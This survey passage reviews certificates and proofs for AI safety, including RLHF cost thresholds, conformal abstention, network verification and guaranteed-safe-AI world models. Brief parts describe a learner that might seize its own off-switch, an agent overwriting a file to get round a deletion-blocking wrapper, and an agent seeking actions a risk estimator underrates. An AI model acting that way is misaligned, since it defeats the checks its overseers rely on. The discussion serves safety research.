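The researchers trained three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and then used a public dataset with separate preferences about helpfulness and harm.

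The guarantee was checked by running the method 30 times on the smallest model, with a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1, which promises a failure probability of at most 10%. Each run used 1,000 training samples drawn with replacement from the same data. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the threshold on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, this result would put the failure probability below 9.5% with 95% confidence. But they weren't fully independent, because they drew on the same data. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

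A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 samples for the safety test, with one run at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The extra caution didn't make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 unseen prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

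The theorem bounds the average score from the learned cost model, which is far from a bound on harm. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and its training loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well, but could make a model that passes at a threshold of 0 fail. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that push harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these out, so their training loss does not tie a score of 0 to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

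Good responses can also offset bad ones in an average. If 90% of responses score −5 and 10% score +40, the average is −0.5 and the model passes. The test may also miss very rare harms. A harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 prompts has a 67% chance of not appearing among 4,000, and then it affects neither the average nor the standard deviation, however severe the harm. The t-test assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when harms are rare and severe. The researchers note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test, but it requires scores with a known upper limit.

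The scores themselves can be wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, show that cost models trained largely on comparisons can rate a harmless response as unsafe because the alternatives were even safer. In one example, the Safe RLHF cost model gave an unsafe score to a response that refused to help someone obtain data from government databases and called the attempt "dangerous and unethical". Their own cost model learns from absolute labels of "safe" and "unsafe" instead, and agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. That is an improvement, but a certificate based on it would still be loose, because if this classifier flagged none of a model's responses, up to about 8% of them could still be harmful, assuming that it errs as often on these responses as it did in the comparison with people.

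A more useful certificate would bound the share of responses that human reviewers judge harmful. If reviewers found no harm in 4,000 responses, that share would be below 0.075% with 95% confidence. This requires 4,000 careful reviews, but no cost model or assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Conformal risk control

A model with too high an error rate may still be usable if it can decline to answer. *Conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) uses fresh labelled examples to determine when the model should decline.

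Suppose the model answers a question only if its confidence score is at least λ. A wrong answer costs 1, and a right answer or an abstention costs 0, so raising λ can never increase the cost. Given n calibration examples and a target α, the method picks the lowest λ for which

$$\frac{\text{number of wrong answers}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

and for which every higher λ meets the same condition. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, it may allow 49 wrong answers. A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any place among the resulting 1,000, so the probability of a wrong answer to it is at most 5%. The added 1 covers the possibility that the new answer is the wrong one. The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally probable.

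This 5% is a share of all questions. If the model answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a stricter version that limits the error rate among the answers given, with 90% confidence. The method tests thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient and stops at the first that fails. It needs no ln k term because the order is fixed in advance. It can select a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

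No choice of threshold can rescue a model that is wrong too often. Let μ be its error rate when it answers everything. If it answers a share p of the questions with an error rate of at most α, and would have been wrong on all the others, then μ is at most αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

$$\text{share of abstentions}\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For a target error of 10%, the averages for the five smaller ones show how much they would have to leave unanswered, even with perfect confidence scores:

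| Task | Error rate | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting structured data (JSON) | 3.3% | 0% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL-2003) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Science and maths questions (MMLU-STEM) | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Open questions (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target between 5% and 20%, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality found a certifiable threshold in 51, and the best of three versions found one in 80. The models are weak by current standards, and a better model would need to abstain less. But the formula applies to any model, and a developer can check it with a simple estimate of μ before trying anything more complicated.

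The certificate also applies only to data from the same source as the examples used to obtain it. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model's error rate was above the target, the answers missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Even for the original source, the guarantee holds only on average across topics. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of input are generally impossible with finite data.

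For longer texts, conformal methods can split a response into claims and delete those with low scores. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the remaining text may be of little use, and that asking a language model to repair it can introduce new false claims. It proposes sampling whole responses in a way that favours the reliable ones.

### Certificates for control policies

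Engineers can also collect fresh data from a robot's control policy after training. Tasdighi and colleagues did this for five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They froze each trained policy, recorded 100 episodes, and fitted a second network to predict the policy's *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting less. Their certificates bound the squared error of these predictions, scaled by the largest return observed, with 96.5% confidence.

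The researchers compared several PAC-Bayes bounds. One is the usual two-way split, with a prior learned from half of the data. Another, *recursive* PAC-Bayes, divides the episodes into six groups of increasing size and uses the predictor from each group as the prior for the next. The averages for the fully trained policies are:

| Body | Test error (two-way split) | Bound, two-way split | Bound, six groups |
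|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Ant | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Walker2d | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Hopper | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.244 |

These bounds are fairly close to the measured errors. The paper concludes that deeper recursion generally tightens them, but for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies, the simple split gave a tighter bound than the six groups did.

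The certificates cover predictability, not safety, and a robot that falls over at the start of every episode has a very predictable return. The researchers also handled dependent data informally. Successive moments in an episode are almost identical, so they kept only every third or fifth sample and treated those as independent. A 1,000-step episode can still leave 200 samples that all reflect the same stumble. Whole episodes are independent, but there are only 100 of them. If the robot fell in none, the 3/n rule would bound its fall rate at 3% of episodes, without assuming anything about what happens within an episode.

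Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, bound the return itself and include the dependence in the theorem. For m recorded runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R and a discount factor γ, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true return}\ge\text{measured return}-R\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma^{2H})\,t_{\text{mix}}}{m(1-\gamma^{2})}\left(\text{KL}+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

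KL is the usual PAC-Bayes divergence, here between distributions over policies. The *mixing time* t_mix is the number of steps after which the robot's situation hardly depends on where it started. The PB-SAC algorithm recomputes the bound at δ = 0.1 every 20,000 training steps, using 100 new runs of 500 steps each, and uses the bound to adjust the policy. On four MuJoCo tasks it learned about as well as SAC, the standard method it extends. The certified return rose as the policies improved, and on Half-Cheetah it became informative within 100,000 steps.

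With their settings and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is about 99R. Even if the divergence is zero, the formula subtracts 1.2R for a mixing time of 1, 11.5R for 100 and 36.5R for 1,000. For a frozen policy, it is simpler to treat each run as one data point and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 returns. That subtracts 10.7R and requires no mixing time, so it gives a better certificate whenever the mixing time is above about 85. The more complicated bound is useful mainly because the algorithm can optimise it during training.

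Nobody knows the exact mixing time of such a system, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how fast the rewards lose their correlation over time and keep the largest estimate so far. An overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate makes it tighter than the data justify. This method handles permanent damage poorly. If a robot breaks for good about once in 100,000 steps, its mixing time is at least of that order, yet 50,000 recorded steps have a 61% chance of containing no breakdown. The researchers define safety as a reliable estimate of performance, rather than as avoiding obstacles.

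### Failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the problem of very rare failures. If a behaviour has a probability far below 1/n, then n samples will almost always contain no example of it, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Any method that distinguishes these two cases has to replace the missing samples with an assumption.

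One approach, used in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), is to extrapolate from each test query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. This can be measured even when it is tiny. For a specific response, for instance, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the exact value. Suppose one query in 10 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, one in 100 above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁴. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will be above 1%, and about one in 100,000 will be close to 100%. A developer could then foresee a failure that none of the test queries produced.

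The forecast assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which it should, but a test set may not reach far enough into the tail to show whether they hold. If a particular phrase unlocks the behaviour and no test query resembles it, the measured probabilities will not reveal the risk. The paper also assumes that past queries are representative of future ones. It suggests updating forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability so far, which would show how close the model is to the unwanted behaviour.

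The other approach is to estimate the small probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that trigger the event, then corrects its estimate for having oversampled them. In principle it needs no assumption about the model's internals, but it does need the exact probability of each input. For the rarest tokens it often found no triggering input, so its estimate was zero.

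*Quadratic logit decomposition* splits each recorded set of activations, the numbers computed inside the network, into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 recordings yield 100 million combinations. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method removes the correlation between them, but they can still depend on each other. If both parts are sometimes large but never at the same time, recombining them creates combinations that can't occur. In the experiments, the method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

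Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a series of more common ones. Twenty steps with a probability of one half each give a total probability of about one in a million. At each step, the algorithm discards the activations furthest from triggering the event, copies the others, and changes the copies at random to get new ones. To keep the new activations realistic, it needs a model of which activations are typical. Parulekar and Liu fitted this model to recorded activations, and any error in its tails carries over to the estimate.

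When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly matched it on the two-layer model. If underestimates were penalised much more heavily, as they would be in an audit for catastrophic failures, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because of its upward bias. But that bias is only a tendency, with no confidence level, so the method's estimates can't serve as upper limits the way 3/n can. The researchers could measure the errors only because they knew the true probabilities for their small models. As they point out, it is infeasible to obtain these by ordinary sampling for a realistic deployment, so an operator couldn't directly check whether an estimate of one in a billion was too low.

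## Can harm be ruled out for each single input or action?

Tests on fresh data put an upper bound on a system's average failure rate, but they can miss an input on which it always fails. A proof needs more than samples to rule out failure for every input in some region, or for the next action. It can use, for example, the network's weights or a model of the world.

### Passing intervals through a network

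*Neural network verification* starts from a set of inputs and computes limits on what a network can output for any of them. The simplest method is *interval propagation*. Suppose the cart has two sensors that read 1.00 and 0.50, each accurate to within 0.01, and it brakes if the second output of a small ReLU network is above 0.3. From the readings x₁ and x₂, the first layer computes

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

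Since x₁ is between 0.99 and 1.01 and x₂ is between 0.49 and 0.51, h₁ is between 1.48 and 1.52 and h₂ is between 0.48 and 0.52. The second layer outputs half the sum and half the difference of h₁ and h₂. Half the difference is at least (1.48 − 0.52)/2 = 0.48, so the cart brakes for all the infinitely many readings within the sensors' accuracy.

The true limits are narrower. Half the difference is exactly x₂, which never falls below 0.49. The interval method misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, and so allows x₁ to be 0.99 in one and 1.01 in the other. If the network repeats the same two layers, the error doubles with each repetition, while the true range stays the same:

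| Layers | Computed range of the second output | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

With ten layers, the method can no longer prove that the cart brakes, although it always does.

*Linear bound propagation* bounds each unit's output with linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers. In this example it gives the exact range at any depth. It loses precision only at units whose input could be either positive or negative. If that input z can range from −1 to 3, the lowest straight line that stays above the unit's output over that range is 3(z + 1)/4, which is 0.75 too high at z = 0. A verifier can remove this error by treating "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases, which is called *branch and bound*, but 50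 such units can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

### What verifiers can prove

The best tools now combine these two methods, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

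Many of the problems ask whether small changes to an image can change a network's answer. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. One set of benchmark networks gave these results:

| Images | Largest change to any pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
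| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Kaulen trained these networks specifically to be certifiable, but 5% of the proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The training also reduced the networks' ordinary accuracy. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues studied classified about 94% of test images correctly.

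The largest network in the competition's benchmarks has 138 million weights, but size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The two transformers that classify images have fewer than 80,000 weights each, because the researchers who proposed them kept them small enough to verify. The closest match to a safety claim about the cart is a set of control problems in which a verifier must show that the system stays safe when it starts in any safe state. The networks in these problems have a few thousand weights, and the state consists of two to six numbers.

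Verifiers can also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* works for larger networks because it needs only their outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) gives this as the reason the method became mainstream after Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 work. An operator makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common output as the prediction of the *smoothed model*.

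Suppose the network answers "stairwell" on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. The vote is then the same for every picture within a distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula holds because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. In the worst case, the network changes its answer at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift between the pictures. If p is 0.99, that boundary is 2.33σ away, so the picture has to move that far before half of its noisy copies are on the other side.

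The operator estimates p by sampling. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, if the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 copies, the certified distance is 0.62 with 99.9% confidence. Using 100,000 copies raises it only to 0.95. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, a distance of 0.62 allows every value to change by about 3 of its 255 steps. Moving the camera slightly usually changes a picture by much more than that.

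The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, so the operator has to run the network many times for each decision. Noise also has no obvious equivalent in text. *CluCERT* notes that replacing words at random can change a sentence's meaning, and that using a language model to repair the noisy copies takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. These models produce whole texts, so the theorem relies on a separate classifier to sort the texts into categories, and that classifier's error rate must have a known upper bound.

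### All the likely responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's output probabilities for a different kind of proof. It builds a tree of possible responses to one prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A checking program then classifies each finished response as acceptable or not. If acceptable responses have a total probability of 0.70 so far, unacceptable ones 0.12 and unresolved ones 0.18, the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.70 and 0.88. Because the method doesn't rely on sampling, these limits need no confidence level.

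The researchers applied this to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. With the same budget, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did.

Proving that a prompt is safe is harder, because the proof must account for responses that together have nearly all of the probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 1,000 steps, the most likely response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and no feasible search covers enough responses. Each proof also covers only one prompt, and any leak that the checker doesn't recognise counts as acceptable.

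### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether knowing how a network works makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. By examining the weights, they found that the networks give each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copy the one that gets the most attention.

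There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the accuracy of such a network by trying them all. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If no smaller number can cause a wrong answer on its own, no mixture of smaller numbers can either, so the proof only needs to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers.

A still shorter proof relies on the full explanation. Wherever the explanation treats part of the network as unimportant, the proof assumes the worst value that part could have. These are the averages over the 151 networks:

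| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with a better way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last two rows differ for the same reason the intervals widened. When a number appears in two terms, taking the worst case of each term separately can give that number two different values. The better method first moves most of the number's effect into one term.

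More accurate explanations also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. But when Gross and colleagues replaced each of four matrices with a simple approximation and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became trivial, even though the actual combined error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, short proofs may not exist for many large models, however well researchers understand their main mechanisms.

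### Listening to the most pessimistic plausible theory

Harm often depends on what happens after a network produces an output, and the network's weights don't determine that. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio imagines a robot facing two doors, with two theories that fit all its data equally well. Under the first, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that adopts only one theory may choose the second and go left, killing people if the first is true, while a robot that considers both will go right.

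Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this idea into a theorem. The system starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, and Bayes' rule turns these into posterior probabilities as data arrive. It then ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

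$$\alpha<\delta\cdot P(\text{true theory}),$$

where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm from any action at any time is at most the highest probability that any plausible theory gives.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to drop off the list of plausible ones. When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Since α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true theory stays on the list as long as its posterior doesn't fall below that threshold. The highest estimate on the list is then at least as high as the true theory's. The data needn't be independent, so the theorem still applies when the agent's actions affect what it observes.

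Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the risk of an action is 0.1%, 5% and 90% under them, respectively. With α = 0.05, the third theory doesn't count as plausible, so the bound is 5%. Lowering α to 0.01 makes the third theory plausible and raises the bound to 90%.

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list, and the smaller that theory's prior, the more cautious the system must be. If the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a theory, as in compression bounds, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. At δ = 0.05, α must then be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Any theory that predicts disaster can block an action until the data make that theory almost that improbable. If its predictions match the true theory's on everything observed so far, it can block the action indefinitely.

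The researchers tested the idea on a choice between ten actions with 1,024 possible theories, where too high a reward causes an explosion. At δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. The system rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward, whereas with α close to 1 it rejected few actions and often caused explosions. For values in between, it did about as well as a simpler rule that averages the risk over all theories. Risks add up over a run, so if each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of one within 25 actions is 93%.

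In realistic settings, the number of theories grows exponentially, so summing over all of them is infeasible. Standard sampling methods tend to stay near one group of plausible theories and miss others. Bengio's group proposes training neural networks to suggest plausible theories, but the networks' errors would then need a bound. The group also asks how to keep the agent from finding actions whose risk the estimator underestimates.

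### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for such guarantees. It has three parts: a *world model* that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so nobody needs to understand the AI system.

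Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But with ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

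They also argue that if AI systems can carry out dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a system can cause a disaster by correctly predicting the results of one plan, while a safety proof needs a model that is right about every plan the verifier might approve. The system's predictions may also be in a form that nobody can check. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

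People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. But if the set includes a person stepping in front of the cart at any moment, a verifier may be unable to approve any action except standing still.

Harm is just as hard to specify. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a definition of harm and detailed knowledge of what happens to people who follow the advice. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful avoids the need for that knowledge, but requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Harm is easier to specify for narrow tasks, such as drug research, where a specification could limit how toxic a proposed molecule may be.

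The best-known attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only with such guarantees. In May 2026, its director, Ammann, described a narrower plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved that strand's £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann writes that AI has progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on such guarantees has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in 2027.

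### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now prove major open theorems and write proofs that a small, separate program can check step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI. This matters most for ordinary software, where the effort of writing proofs used to grow too fast with the size of the program. Ammann notes that verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, have withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter that carries people.

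Easier proofs can also guarantee limits on what a large model does, without any analysis of its weights. Suppose all of an agent's commands pass through a small program that blocks file deletions unless a person has approved them. A proof that the program does this correctly covers every output the model could produce, including outputs an attacker causes.

Control systems can benefit in a similar way. Finding a proof that a controller is safe may be difficult, but AI can search for a *certificate*, a function whose properties imply safety and are easier to check. Suppose the cart is a distance d from the stairwell, moving towards it at speed v, and can slow down at a rate of a. A suitable certificate is

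$$B=d-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

the distance left over after an emergency stop. During full braking, d shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance, so B stays constant. If the cart always brakes fully when B reaches 0, it can never go over the edge.

With a = 2 metres per second squared and a speed of 1 metre per second, the cart can wait until it is 25 cm from the edge to brake. If the floor is wet and a is really 1, it needs 50 cm to stop, so it goes over the edge at about 0.7 metres per second. The proof is still valid and a checker would accept it, because the error is in the value of a. Measuring the brakes on a wet floor would reveal this error, which a better prover wouldn't find.

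The program that blocks deletions has a different gap, because an agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting the file with an empty one. The proof would be correct, but whoever wrote the specification had not thought of this kind of harm.

Better provers also can't remove proven limits. No prover can find an efficient learning algorithm for the worst cases that Weisz and colleagues constructed, or a short proof about a network when no short proof exists. Ammann expects trust in the software and certificates that AI can verify to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

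## Would a valid guarantee still hold for a deployed model?

A theorem protects a model's users only if its assumptions hold for that model. The developers must have used the learning algorithm that the theorem covers, the situations the model is used in must come from the source the theorem assumes, and the quantity it bounds must track the harm that people care about. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem guarantees nothing about the model, even though its proof is still correct.

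Guarantees about behaviour during learning depend on the first condition, but held-out bounds don't, because they apply to any frozen model regardless of its training.

### An undiscovered regret bound for deep learning

The algorithms that provably keep a tabular learner safe count visits or weigh a list of hypotheses. Developers train large models by gradient descent, which does neither. Vanessa Kosoy, who proved the regret bound for a learner that delegates to an adviser, thinks that deep reinforcement learning nevertheless satisfies a bound that nobody has found yet. Her claim concerns *Bayesian regret*, the average regret over worlds w drawn from a prior P:

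$$\text{Bayesian regret}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[V_w^{*}-V_w^{\pi}\right].$$

Kosoy argues that a reinforcement learning algorithm counts as reasonable only if its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She thinks deep reinforcement learning meets this condition, although nobody can yet say what the right prior is or how fast the regret shrinks.

Her argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no algorithm can learn every task. Yet brains and deep networks learn a huge variety of tasks, so they must be good at some particular class of hypotheses that describes much of the real world. Because these learners are so general, she expects the class to have a simple description. She also cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express.

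In an interview with Petillo, Kosoy acknowledged that this class has no mathematical description yet, except in simple cases such as networks with two or three layers. The class can't include every function a network can represent, because training one network to imitate another is sometimes infeasible.

Much depends on which priors count as "natural". A cart that always drives north has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that contains only worlds where north is best. Even under a sensible prior, the bound only limits average regret across worlds, and regret in a world with prior probability p can be up to 1/p times that average. If average regret is 0.1% of the available reward, regret in a world with prior probability 1% could be as high as 10%. For a world with prior probability below 0.1%, the bound allows the loss of all available reward.

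### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated this with Kosoy in 2021, doubts that human-level learners with strong guarantees exist. He accepts that a program that only updates the probabilities of hypotheses might have a regret bound, but expects such programs to fall far short of human ability.

Byrnes gives the example of a world in which nobody has thought of information entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A learner could in principle discover the concept by eliminating every worse way of describing the world, but there are far too many to eliminate. People instead notice a puzzling pattern, decide to pursue it, try things out, and gradually learn which lines of thought are productive. Byrnes thinks a human-level learner has to do the same, and so must plan and pursue goals in its own thinking.

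A learner like that can be dangerous before anyone uses what it has learned. If it is trying to understand the world better, it may work out that taking control of its own off-switch would help. If its goals differ from the objective in the theorem, it probably won't do well on that objective. Byrnes therefore expects that either nobody will ever prove performance guarantees for human-level learners, or the proofs will need a lemma showing that the learner's goals match the objective. Anyone who could prove that lemma would already have solved the alignment problem, so the regret bound would add little.

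Kosoy replied that such a lemma would itself be some kind of performance guarantee, which would make the argument circular. She also said that a learner with a rich class of hypotheses doesn't have to eliminate them one at a time, since it could start with a rough hypothesis and keep adding detail. She added that one can prove a guarantee without anticipating the concepts a learner will invent, just as AlphaGo's programmers built it without anticipating the strategies it found in the game of Go.

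She also sketched how a learner could pursue intermediate goals without any lemma about them. When the world has fast and slow layers, such as the cart's moves within an aisle and its trips between aisles, a policy for the fast layer works like a single action in the slow one. Under some assumptions, a learner should be able to control such a world with far less computation than you would expect from its number of states.

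The main question is whether anyone can prove that a learner performs well without examining what it is trying to do. Byrnes pointed out that there is no performance guarantee for the human brain or for AlphaGo. Kosoy answered that this shows only that nobody has done the work. Large language models have since provided more evidence for her premise that very general learners exist. But developers now train them partly by rewarding successful chains of reasoning, which is close to the kind of learning Byrnes had in mind. The models' success also doesn't show that the class of things they can learn has a simple description.

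The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this gap as an open research problem. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, calls for guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware. Much existing theory concerns idealised agents such as Solomonoff inductors, which weigh every possible program and can't run on any computer. AISI wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets a computer find both the best plan and the Bayesian regret in time polynomial in a hypothesis's description length.

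In the cart example, any of the 400 state-action pairs could be slippery, so a hypothesis takes 400 bits to describe. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of that length needs on the order of 160,000 steps, while one that checks every hypothesis needs 2⁴⁰⁰. AISI knows of no prior work on this question. A solution would also apply only to agents built that way, unless someone proved that a network trained by gradient descent behaves like one of them.

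### What a change in the data costs

Most error bounds, including the compression bound for Qwen's mathematics answers, assume that the situations a deployed model encounters come from the same source as the data used to calculate the bound. If the source changes by a known or limited amount, a weaker bound may still hold.

Suppose testers run the cart 10,000 times without a fall, which puts its fall rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In the tests, 1% of runs started near the stairwell, but in use 10% do. All the remaining risk could be in those starts, which are now ten times as common, so the limit rises tenfold, to 0.3%. In general, if no situation is more than W times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of W. Testers who know the mix of situations in use in advance can avoid this increase by testing with the same mix.

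Other limits on the change are much less useful for rare failures. Suppose 3 million clean trials have put the failure rate in testing below one in a million:

| Limit on the change | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| No situation is more than 10 times as likely | at most 0.001% |
| No event's probability changes by more than 1 percentage point | at most about 1% |
| KL divergence of use from testing is at most 0.1 nats | at most about 1.2% |
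| None | up to 100% |

The third limit holds because the kl divergence between the two failure rates can't exceed the KL divergence between the two sources. A divergence of 0.1 nats is small enough that an observer would need about 30 examples before the evidence favoured the right source by 20 to 1, but it could still make a failure 12,000 times as common.

Some of the earlier theorems allow for change. Plaut and colleagues' bounds, for example, include a 1/σ term because they let the distribution of states change within a limit. A verifier's proof for every input in a region holds under any distribution on that region, but doesn't cover inputs outside it. The tabular safety theorems allow the learner to change its own policy, and therefore the states it visits, but they fail if the environment's dynamics change partway through, for example if the floor becomes more slippery.

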